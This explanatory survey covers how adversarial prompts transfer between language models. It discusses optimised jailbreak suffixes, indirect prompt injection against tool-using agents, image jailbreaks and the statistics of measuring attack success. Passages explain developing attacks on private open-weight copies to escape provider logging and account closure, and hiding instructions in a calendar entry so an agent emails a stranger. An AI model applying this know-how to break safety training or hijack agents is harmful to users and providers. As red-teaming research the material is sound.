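# Cross-model transfer of adversarial prompts and what it is worth to attackers

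## What it means for an attack to transfer, and how transfer is measured

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. An adversarial prompt is text that gets a model to comply with such requests anyway, or to act against the person using it. Attackers usually develop a prompt on one model. Sometimes it also works on a model they didn't use during development, perhaps one from a different company. Researchers call this transfer.

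Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested transfer much as an attacker would. They set up Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run privately), as an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as email and a calendar. In one test, the user asks who else is coming to an event. The calendar entry contains the answer, but also an instruction to email a stranger, surrounded by gibberish that a program had adjusted until Qwen followed the instruction. Across 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, attacks of this type succeeded in 24.1% of attempts on Qwen. The researchers then tried attacks developed on small open models, without further adjustment, on GPT-5, a commercial OpenAI model whose parameters are not public, and the attacks did not transfer.

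That attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides hostile instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The victim is usually the agent's own user. In a jailbreak, the user is typically the attacker and wants help that the model's safety training was meant to rule out. Both kinds of attack can use machine-optimised gibberish. When the gibberish follows a request and is meant to stop the model refusing, it is called an adversarial suffix. Other attacks use ordinary language, such as a role-play or an urgent order from someone pretending to be an administrator. Hofer and colleagues also had a language model write readable injections of this sort, and those did better on Qwen, at 45.2%.

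### Access to the target

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by how much the attacker can see of the target model, which is the model the attacker ultimately wants to break. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can observe its internal computations, so a program can calculate which changes to a prompt would bring the model closer to complying. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts, read the answers and revise. With no-box access, the attacker gets no feedback from the target while preparing the attack.

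In a transfer attack, the attacker develops a prompt on a source model, often with white-box access, before trying it on the target. The attacker can use feedback from the source model to improve the prompt, whereas some no-box attacks use prompts written by hand without such feedback. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes the worry that a malicious user could prepare an exploit on an open-weight model and immediately apply it to a closed one.

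Developing an attack offline, on a private copy of a model, lets an attacker make as many attempts as the hardware allows without a provider watching. Querying a commercial model normally requires an account, leaves logs that the provider can inspect, and is subject to usage limits. A few thousand failed jailbreaks in a row might also get the account closed or alert the provider to the weakness.

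The price is that the attacker doesn't find out whether the prompt works on the target until it arrives there. When Hofer and colleagues let their attack-writing model query GPT-5 and revise its injections, about 5% of attempts succeeded. That is a low rate, but it beats the imported gibberish. (The comparison changes the type of attack as well as the level of access, so contact with the target may not deserve all the credit.)

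### Across requests, across models

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of transfer in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. Inter-model transfer means that a suffix optimised on one model also works on another. Intra-model transfer means that a suffix optimised for one harmful request also works on other requests to the same model. Some suffixes in their experiments failed on the request they were optimised for but succeeded on others.

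An attack that works on many requests or scenarios is called universal, but a universal attack can still fail on every model except its source. Hofer and colleagues saw something close to this. Injections that they optimised over a set of tasks worked well on unseen tasks and in new domains, but attacks from the small open models failed on GPT-5. Evidence that an attack is universal should therefore count as only weak evidence that it will transfer to other models.

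### Where the idea comes from

Researchers knew about transfer before modern chatbots existed. By 2014 they had found that small, deliberate changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it, and that other networks often mislabeled the altered picture too, including those with a different design or different training examples.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, turned this into an attack on commercial services. They sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon, trained an imitation on its answers, and built altered inputs against the imitation. Amazon's classifier got 96.19% of these inputs wrong, and the same procedure gave 88.94% against Google's. The attackers knew nothing about how the targets worked inside, but the attack wasn't strictly no-box because they needed the queries to train the imitation.

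It isn't obvious that attacks on language models transfer at these rates, partly because Papernot and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. A classifier of handwritten digits can mislabel each picture in nine ways, whereas a jailbreak has to produce one particular kind of answer. In their digit experiments, they also strengthened the attack until nearly every altered picture fooled the source model, so the transfer rate would be almost the same whether they divided by all the attacks they built or only by those that worked on the source. Transfer rates still varied widely between models. Pictures built against one simple type of classifier fooled other classifiers of that type more than 94% of the time, while in the least favourable pairing only 0.82% fooled a neural network.

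### Three rates from one experiment

With language models the source success rate is often far below 100%, and then the choice of denominator matters a lot. Suppose an attacker writes 100 prompts and tries each of them once on a source model and once on a target:

| | Works on target | Fails on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on source | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Fails on source | 5 | 55 | 60 |

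Angell and colleagues call a jailbreak transferable if success on the source implies success on the target. Of the 40 prompts that worked on the source, 10 also worked on the target, so the rate under this definition is 25%. Tan and colleagues divide the number of prompts that work on both models by the number tried, which gives 10%. *JailBound* (2026) reports the success rate on the target regardless of the source result, so the 5 prompts in the bottom row, which worked only on the target, also count and the rate is 15%. Tan and colleagues and *JailBound* both call their measure the "transfer success rate".

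All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 10% figure is the product of the 40% success rate on the source and the 25% transfer rate among the prompts that worked there. A stronger attack that worked on 80 of the 100 source attempts would double it to 20%, even if each working prompt were no more likely to transfer. The 25% figure is closer to what an attacker working offline would want to know, because that attacker can discard the 60 failures before sending anything.

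In the bottom row, which covers prompts that failed the test on the source, 5 of 60 prompts (about 8%) work on the target. Prompts that passed the test are therefore three times as likely to work on the target, so testing on the source helps an attacker choose prompts. If both rows had shown 25%, the result would mean only that the target is easy to break.

Requests that a model would answer without any attack can inflate measured transfer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to three open-weight models with no attack attached. According to a language model that served as one of their judges (a judge is the program that decides whether an answer counts as a success), Llama 2 and Qwen3 complied with none of them and Vicuna complied with 24%. Any attack prompt transferred to Vicuna would be credited with some successes it didn't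 cause. Some of the requests in circulation aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Ball and colleagues leave requests that succeed without a suffix out of their transfer plots, which seems like the minimum precaution.

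An attack may not work a second time even on its source, the model it originally fooled. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), an analysis of a large public prompt-hacking competition, reports that prompts which had fooled ChatGPT did poorly when the organisers tried them on ChatGPT again. OpenAI had updated the model in between, which may explain much of that. But the success rate on FLAN-T5, which the organisers could run themselves, also fell short of the 100% they expected. The share of once-successful attacks that succeed again on the same source is the re-run rate, and a transfer rate means little without it. If only 60% of attacks work again on the source, a transfer rate of 30% should be compared with 60% rather than 100%.

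### One answer or the best of ten

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and full compliance on the next. Angell and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers to every prompt and scored each from 0 to 1. They call the average score the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. In their main analysis, they use strength on the source model to predict whether success on the target model is at least 0.5.

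The gap between a typical answer and the best answer can be very large. If a prompt works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 10%, the chance of success within ten attempts is about 65%. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts.

Sets of prompts with the same average success rate can still differ in how often the best of several answers succeeds. Suppose 100 prompts have an average success rate of 10% on the target. If ten of them always work and ninety never do, taking the best of ten answers to each prompt still gives 10%. If every prompt works a tenth of the time, it gives 65%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 2 chat models. When they increased the randomness of the answers, the average success rate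 of a single answer hardly changed except at the highest settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose.

They also gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, at a high level of randomness. The success rate was 83% when they counted the best of 50 answers. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, under a slightly different judge. A study that gives the target model many chances could thus report a high transfer rate even if no attack transferred.

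The appropriate count depends on the attacker. Someone at a chat window can retry, so the best of ten fairly describes their chances. If someone hides an instruction in an email, the model may read it only once, so the single-answer rate is more appropriate. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) uses another mixture. It takes one answer from a large source model and several from a small target, and averages the share of the small model's answers that succeed alongside the large model's single result.

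### Who decides what counts as success

The simplest judge is a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If none of them appears in the answer, the attack counts as a success. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can greatly overcount successes. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across 150 combinations of request and model, the attack's success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching, but 2.7% by a language-model judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. When the researchers read Vicuna's 50 final answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

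Errors like this especially distort measurements of transfer. A suffix optimised against one model may be little more than noise to another, which may ramble in response. Because the rambling contains no refusal, a phrase-matching judge counts it as a transferred jailbreak. Even when a jailbreak does get past the refusal, the model's help may be poor. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that jailbreaks which defeat safety training also tend to make the model less capable, and that the automated judges then in use rated jailbreaks as considerably more successful than human readers did.

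If an attack's true success rate is *a*, and the judge recognises a share *t* of real successes and wrongly passes a share *f* of failures, the measured rate will on average be *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that two models with the same true rate of 50% can have measured rates of 46% and 60%, even if the judge is 80% accurate on both, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The source and target in a transfer study are different models, so this could make an attack appear to gain or lose strength when it is transferred.

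Judge errors distort low transfer rates most. A judge that recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 5.8% of failures would report a true rate of 50% as about 48%, but a true rate of 2% as about 7.5%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six current judges with human labels on 400 answers, and 5.8% was the lowest false-positive rate it found. The distortion may be smaller on the most robust models, because flat refusals give a judge fewer chances to go wrong. Still, a reported transfer rate of a few per cent is hard to distinguish from zero unless someone has read the answers.

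A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is judging. On a second set of 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, Mu found that more than a third of the successes reported by the JailbreakBench judge were failures according to the human labels. Ball and colleagues used the JailbreakBench instructions with a different model, checked a sample against human readers, and found 98.65% agreement. Phrase matching is also still in use. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 refusal phrases as its main judge for some 215,000 answers, because it costs nothing, and also reports results from a language-model judge.

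Experiments on agents can avoid much of this problem. Hofer and colleagues used a test environment that checks whether the email was sent or the money was moved, so deciding whether an attack succeeded doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the model's answer.

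## Theory: which kinds of attack should transfer

Researchers first tried to explain transfer in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as dogs and ships. The same change to a picture, too small for a person to notice, can fool several classifiers. This would be surprising if each classifier's mistakes were accidents of its own training.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples result from the patterns classifiers learn from their training data. A classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the right label, including faint patterns that people can't see. The paper defines a feature as a function that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry a picture looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives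 the worst small change an attacker could make. Features that are useful but not robust leave a classifier open to attack, because a tiny change to the pixels can make these features point to the wrong label. Classifiers that learn from similar pictures will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a change that fools one should often fool another.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features carry real information. They took pictures from a ten-category collection, altered each one slightly so that a standard classifier put it in a randomly chosen category, and relabelled it with that category. The new labels looked like nonsense to a person, but a new classifier trained only on these pictures still got 63.3% of ordinary test pictures right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing.

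In a harsher version, the false label depended on the true one, so the visible content of the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on these pictures. The better a design learned from them, the more often attacks from the original classifier fooled normally trained networks of that design. This fits the idea that shared fragile features cause transfer, although five designs is a small sample. They also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

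### Alignment and complexity

How much of an attack's effect should survive the move to another model? Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived an approximate answer. A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises it fastest. The attacker can compute the source model's gradient but not the target's. Write *g* for the target's gradient and θ for the angle between the two. If the attacker makes a small change of length ε along the source's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

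ε × ‖*g*‖ × cos θ

An attacker with the target's own parameters would have θ = 0 and do the full damage of ε‖*g*‖. So cos θ is the share of white-box damage that remains after transfer, and ‖*g*‖ measures how sensitive the target is to any attack.

The formula assumes that the loss is roughly a straight slope near the input. In practice a complicated source model can have a bumpy loss, and the attack may end up exploiting a bump that would vanish if someone retrained the model on slightly different data. Demontis and colleagues therefore add a third factor, which is how much the source's loss varies from one training sample to another. In tests on handwritten digits and Android malware, simpler source models generally gave attacks that transferred better. On the digits, this held even when the source models had only a fifth of the training data. (These comparisons are between simpler and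 more complex versions of the same learning algorithm, so they don't imply that a small language model is a better source than a large one.)

Later work suggests that the shared features needn't be fragile. Developers can make a classifier more robust by training it on attacked pictures, which reduces its reliance on fragile features. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that such classifiers are a good source of transferable attacks, apparently because attacks on them target general features of the pictured object that many other classifiers also use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found that attacks transfer between robust classifiers, even ones with different designs, but found only weak transfer between robust and ordinary classifiers. The two papers disagree about how widely attacks from robust models transfer, but both give reason to doubt that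 making every model more robust would also make their weaknesses more different.

### Changing the input or changing the representation

Shared features don't obviously explain why some attacks transfer so much worse than others. Altered pictures transfer between classifiers and some text jailbreaks transfer between language models, but researchers who optimised pictures to jailbreak vision-language models (which take pictures and text and answer in text) found almost no transfer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that transfer depends on where the attacker makes the change. An input-space attack changes the text or picture that the model receives. A representation-space attack changes the internal numbers that the model computes from its input. On this account, representation-space attacks should transfer less well because each model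 encodes the same input in its own way.

They prove the point for a pair of networks that give exactly the same output for every input. The first network turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*), which is a list of *H* numbers. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If *w* is the list of weights, called the readout, the output is

*f*(*x*) = *w*ᵀφ(*x*)

The second network holds the same information in a different arrangement. Its representation is *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and its readout is *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix, so the rearrangement loses nothing. Suppose the attacker adds a change δ to the input. The second network's output is then

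(*Q*ᵀ*w*)ᵀ*Q*⁻¹φ(*x* + δ) = *w*ᵀ*QQ*⁻¹φ(*x* + δ) = *w*ᵀφ(*x* + δ)

The matrices cancel, and the result is exactly the first network's output on the altered input. Every input-space attack therefore does the same harm to both networks. (This hardly needs algebra, since networks that agree on every input must also agree on the altered ones.)

Now suppose the attacker leaves the input alone and adds δ to the representation. The first network's output becomes *w*ᵀ(φ(*x*) + δ) = *f*(*x*) + *w*ᵀδ. The second network's output becomes

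(*Q*ᵀ*w*)ᵀ(*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) + δ) = *w*ᵀφ(*x*) + *w*ᵀ*Q*δ = *f*(*x*) + *w*ᵀ*Q*δ

This time *Q* doesn't cancel. The harm is *w*ᵀδ to the first network and *w*ᵀ*Q*δ to the second. These could be equal for a particular δ, but they are equal for every δ only if *w*ᵀ*Q* = *w*ᵀ. The second network's readout is *Q*ᵀ*w*, so this condition means that both networks have the same readout.

For example, suppose two networks each represent an input as two numbers. The first network outputs its first number. The second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order and outputs its second number, so the networks agree on every input. But if an attacker adds 1 to the first number in each representation, the first network's output rises by 1 and the second network's doesn't change.

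### How much harm survives a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues also calculate what happens if *Q* is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The attacker can add a change of length at most ε to the representation. The most harmful choice against the first network points along the readout, so δ = ε*w*/‖*w*‖, and the harm is ε‖*w*‖. The same change does harm of ε*w*ᵀ*Qw*/‖*w*‖ to the second network. Dividing the second harm by the first gives the transfer ratio:

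*R* = *w*ᵀ*Qw* / ‖*w*‖² = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between *w* and *Qw*. Because the rotation is random, *Qw* is equally likely to point in any direction. *R* is the component of *Qw* along *w*, as a fraction of *Qw*'s length. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average of *R* is 0. The squares of a unit vector's *H* components add up to 1, and in a random direction they all have the same average, so the average of *R*² is 1/*H*, which is also the variance because the mean is 0.

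For *H* = 4,096, the representation length in several of the language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that Gupta and colleagues tested, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 1.6%. Ignoring the sign, the effect on the second network averages about 1.2% of the original harm, and half the time it is in the wrong direction for the attacker. The paper also gives an upper bound of 2 exp(−(*H* − 1)*t*²/2) on the chance that the ratio is at least *t* in either direction. For a tenth of the original harm, the bound is less than three in a billion.

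The formula from Demontis and colleagues also includes the cosine of an angle, but that angle is between two gradients with respect to the same input. Similar training can align those gradients, whereas in the random-rotation model each network has its own internal coordinates and nothing aligns them.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten image classifiers with the same design and training pictures, which differed only in their random seed. They looked for a single change that would make one classifier, the source, move 20 pictures from one category to another, then tried it on the others. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the source, or slightly less well, but changes to the representation partway through the network rarely worked on the others. Making the change larger didn't help, nor did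 optimising it against up to seven classifiers at once. Attacks on the first layer occasionally transferred somewhat, perhaps because the classifiers' representations hadn't yet diverged much. Since the classifiers shared a design and a training set, differences in what they had learned are unlikely to explain the failures.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts. A language model normally converts each word or word fragment into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. With a soft prompt, the attacker optimises the vectors directly instead of choosing words. The researchers tested eight models in three groups. Models in the same group used vectors of the same length, so a soft prompt from one could be used on the others. The researchers optimised prompts of 80 vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests. Many of these prompts worked on the model they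 were optimised on, but they had almost no effect on the other models.

This evidence is weaker than the classifier result. The optimisation was erratic, and success on the source model varied a lot between random starts. The comparison with text is also indirect, because Gupta and colleagues didn't run text suffixes on the same eight models but cite an earlier study of different ones.

Soft prompts fail to transfer even for harmless tasks. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) moved them between BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models whose vectors both contain 768 numbers, and accuracy was around 0.1%. Neither model has refusal training, so differences in refusal can't explain the failure. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) explains that a vector's position in one model's space has no particular meaning in another's, and reports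 that replacing each vector with the nearest word doesn't help.

Representation-space attacks can transfer between models whose representations are closely aligned. Soft prompts transferred well among fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, where the average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. But soft prompts are of little direct use against a commercial chatbot, because an attacker can normally send it only text, images and other ordinary inputs.

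Text suffixes gave much more mixed results. Gupta and colleagues optimised suffixes on pairs of vision-language models from a set of 16, then tested each suffix on the remaining 14 without images. A language model judged the answers to harmful requests that the researchers hadn't used during optimisation. For a single suffix, the success rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the target. Transfer seemed stronger when the target contained the same underlying language model as the sources, so some of the best results may come from closely related models. The image-processing component made little or no difference, as expected in a test without images.

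Transfer rates ranging from 0 to 100% are consistent with the claim that input-space attacks *can* transfer, but they also mean that knowing an attack is text isn't enough to predict whether it will work on a given target.

### The image jailbreaks that didn't transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, reports the most extensive of the failures that Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain. Rylan Schaeffer is an author of both papers. He and his 2024 coauthors studied more than 40 open-weight vision-language models. In these models, an image encoder processes the picture, a small network called a connector or projector converts the result into vectors that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

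Researchers optimised pictures to make a model give harmful and useful answers to many different requests. This always worked on the model they attacked, but the pictures had almost no effect on other models, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. A picture optimised against eight models at once broke all eight, but none outside the group. Breaking eight models took about as many optimisation steps as breaking one, so the extra models seem to have constrained the picture little.

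The researchers found partial transfer in two cases. In the first, four models started from identical parameters, and three of them were trained on the same data as the fourth plus some extra. An image optimised on the fourth model raised the other three models' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the fourth. In the second case, the researchers optimised an image on a model after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of the same model. The image's effect faded as training went on. After three passes, the model scored about 40% with the image, not far above its score of roughly 30% without an attack.

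Another closely related model resisted completely. Its training had an extra first stage that changed only the connector, so it effectively entered the main stage with a different connector. This suggests that how pictures reach the language model matters a lot. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised a picture against eight very similar models at once, it worked almost perfectly on most of the held-out models but still did not work on this one. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a closed commercial model to optimise against.

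Gupta and colleagues explain the failures by treating attacks through pictures as close to representation-space attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of their paper, contrasts text, which enters through "a shared, discrete tokenizer" (a program that splits text into pieces), with pictures, which go through a connector specific to each model. Their measurements offer some support for this explanation. No two of the vision-language models they compared represented the same pictures similarly just after the connector. When they bypassed the connector and optimised its output directly against the language model, the attacks transferred.

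The proof can't explain the failures by itself, because its definitions count altering a picture as an input-space attack. If two models computed the same function of pictures and text, the attack would work on both. The explanation also requires that these models respond differently to the same strange picture, which is plausible but needs experimental evidence.

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture instead that a picture gives the attacker too much freedom. There are roughly 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 word fragments, but about 10^1,900,000 possible pictures of the size they used. With so many options, the optimiser can easily find a picture that exploits peculiarities of the source model, or even of eight source models at once.

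More recently, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports image jailbreaks that transfer strongly across models, and attributes the earlier failures to overfitting to a single source model. That can't fully explain them, because optimising against eight models hadn't helped either, though eight may still be far too few to constrain the optimiser. The earlier failures thus seem to reflect the attack methods of the time at least as much as any general resistance to image attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues had explicitly left open the possibility that transferable image attacks exist.

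### Models that compute different functions

Real language models don't compute the same function, so the guarantee of perfect transfer doesn't apply to them. Approximate agreement would be nearly as good, because if two models' outputs differ by at most η on both the original and altered inputs, the harm to one differs from the harm to the other by at most 2η. But the models have to agree on the altered input, which may look like nothing in either model's training data. Two models could answer ordinary questions almost identically and still respond very differently to a string of gibberish.

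*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studied small networks that store more features than they have internal dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can exploit the overlaps. The paper proves that if two networks arrange their features identically except for a rotation, the most effective changes to the input are the same for both. But separately trained networks didn't always end up with matching arrangements. The share of attacks that transferred was 98% when the features in the training data were all correlated with one another, 33% when they were correlated only in pairs, and 5% when they were uncorrelated. All of these were input-space attacks, so attacks that change the input don't always transfer.

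The prediction that representation-space attacks won't transfer also assumes that networks differ by a random rotation, which may not be true of real networks. Gupta and colleagues mention the hypothesis that models' representations become more alike as models grow. If that's right, these attacks might begin to transfer between independently developed models.

Refusal training makes the transfer of jailbreaks harder to predict. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may share features, but each company does refusal training with its own examples and rules. If that training leaves different gaps, a jailbreak that works on one model could fail on another even though both interpret the request similarly.

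## Experiments with machine-optimised suffixes

Much of the debate about transfer between language models goes back to an experiment by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023). In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, they optimised suffixes on small open-weight models and then tried them on the leading commercial chatbots. A program repeatedly changed pieces of a suffix and kept the changes that made the open-weight models more likely to begin their answers by agreeing to help. It optimised the suffix for 25 harmful requests at once, to make it universal, and for several models at once, in the hope that it would also work on others.

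The researchers made three suffixes. They optimised two of them, in separate runs, on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and the third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open-weight chatbot. Then they attached the suffixes to 388 harmful requests that they hadn't used during optimisation. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded on each commercial model:

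| Target | No suffix | Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna-and-Guanaco suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

For the last column, Zou and colleagues tried all three suffixes, plus a longer one that joined them, and counted a request as a success if at least one of the four worked. For PaLM 2, a Google model, they also sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any answer was, so the 66.0% could reflect as many as 32 answers per request. In the paper's introduction, they quote these pooled figures for PaLM 2 and Claude 2, along with a rate of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that doesn't quite match the table.

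Someone at a chat window can try four suffixes, so the pooled rates have some practical value. But an attacker who has to pick one suffix in advance should expect a success rate closer to those in the middle columns, and even the Vicuna column slightly overstates it because the researchers chose the better suffix after seeing the results.

Not every success was due to the suffixes, either. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests when the researchers attached nothing, and with 13.1% when they asked it to start its answer by agreeing. The best single suffix beat that plain-English instruction by about 21 percentage points. On Claude 2, the pooled rate of 2.1% corresponds to about 8 of the 388 requests.

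Zou and colleagues suspected that the choice of source model had a lot to do with why the suffixes worked so much better against GPT-3.5 than against Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it in effect an imitation of GPT-3.5. Researchers working on image classifiers already knew that attacks transfer well between a model and its imitation. Claude 2's low rate might therefore show only that nobody had used an imitation of Claude as the source. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this by building such imitations. They reported that a suffix from Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's answers transferred better than suffixes from other sources, but that result is an average over several commercial targets, so it doesn't show whether the suffix had the advantage against Claude in particular that the imitation theory predicts.

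They also noticed that Claude's chat interface seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model, which may have lowered the success rate there.

During the run on four source models, transfer to the commercial models improved for the first half of the optimisation and then got worse, even though the suffix kept improving slightly on the source models. An attacker without access to the target wouldn't know when to stop. One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded. A suffix that fails at first may therefore work after a little rewording of the request, provided the attacker can make a few queries.

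### Thirteen open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) challenged the idea that such suffixes, which they call "triggers", transfer reliably. They repeated the optimisation with the same three groups of source models, made three suffixes for each group, and tested them on 13 open-weight models.

Meade and colleagues measured success more strictly than the 2023 study. They subtracted each model's success rate without the suffix, averaged over the three suffixes instead of picking the best, and used a smaller, more varied set of requests, because 25 of the original ones contained the word "bomb". They also replaced the 2023 study's phrase matching, which tends to overcount successes, with Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content. But they tested transfer on the same 25 requests they had used to optimise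 the suffixes, which made the attacker's task easier.

Even so, transfer was uneven. Suffixes from two of the three groups worked to some extent on the chatbot MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the Vicuna-only groups worked on Guanaco-7B. They failed on OpenChat-3.5. On the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Gemma and one of the two Starling models, the average gain from a suffix was zero.

Meade and colleagues attribute this pattern to how developers trained each model to refuse. Six of the 13 models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes almost never transferred to these six, but often transferred to the other seven, which had learned mainly by imitating example answers.

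Their best evidence for this explanation comes from fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2, which has no refusal training, to imitate the answers of the preference-trained Llama 2 chat model. Without any attack, the imitation seemed about as safe as the chat model. It gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five test sets, compared with 0% for the chat model. But when they optimised suffixes directly on each model, the imitation broke within the first few steps, while the chat model took much longer and was harder to break. So a model can learn when to refuse from another model's answers without learning to keep refusing under attack.

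That experiment is convincing about imitation, but it doesn't show that preference training itself makes the difference. GPT-3.5 had also had preference training, and Meade and colleagues themselves reproduced the 2023 transfer to it, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. In the experiments by Ball and colleagues described below, Qwen2.5, a more recent preference-trained model, was much easier to break than either of the Llama models. The content and amount of the training presumably matter more than the type.

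Nor did it help to start from the preference-trained models. Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes on nine sources, each consisting of one or two such models, and found no consistent transfer from any of them. Suffixes from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and the reverse failed too, although Zou and colleagues had found that suffixes from the smaller Vicuna nearly always worked on larger ones. (Transfer to models that someone has fine-tuned from the source's own parameters is a separate matter.)

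Many of these suffixes hardly worked on the models they were optimised on, so they reveal little about transfer. Those optimised on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points. Of the three suffixes that the researchers optimised on both Llama 2 models together, two got no harmful answers from either. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% success on unseen requests for a suffix optimised directly on the smaller Llama 2, so either the optimisation is very erratic or the judges differ a lot, and probably both.

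Meade and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the 2023 findings, and that suffixes which transfer to preference-trained models may well exist. They object to the word "reliable". They call the method unreliable because most runs fail to produce a good suffix, and they call transfer inconsistent because a suffix from one source fails on most other models. An attacker could tolerate both problems, since someone able to do many runs needs only one good suffix. The pooled figures from 2023 are closer to what that attacker can achieve, while the 2024 averages are closer to the result of a single run. A later version of the 2024 paper has a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

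They also found that suffixes can be universal without transferring. On four of the models without preference training, suffixes did better on 25 unseen requests than on the 25 used to optimise them, and they worked on requests from quite different domains, such as hate speech. However, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that some suffixes work on far more requests than others.

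*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports lower success rates for commercial models than the 2023 paper did. Transferred suffixes succeeded 15.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 17.0% on GPT-4, compared with 9.0% for suffixes used directly against Llama 2. The paper takes these results as a sign of weaknesses that many models share, but they could equally mean that the GPT models were easier to break than Llama 2. GPT-4's 17.0% isn't far above the 13.1% that Zou and colleagues got from the same model with one plain sentence, although the requests and judges differed.

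### What a successful suffix changes inside a model

Meade and colleagues showed that some models resist suffixes better than others, but did not show how a successful suffix works. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* suggests that the suffix draws the source model's focus away from the words that reveal harmful intent, and that the same suffix often fails to do this in the target model.

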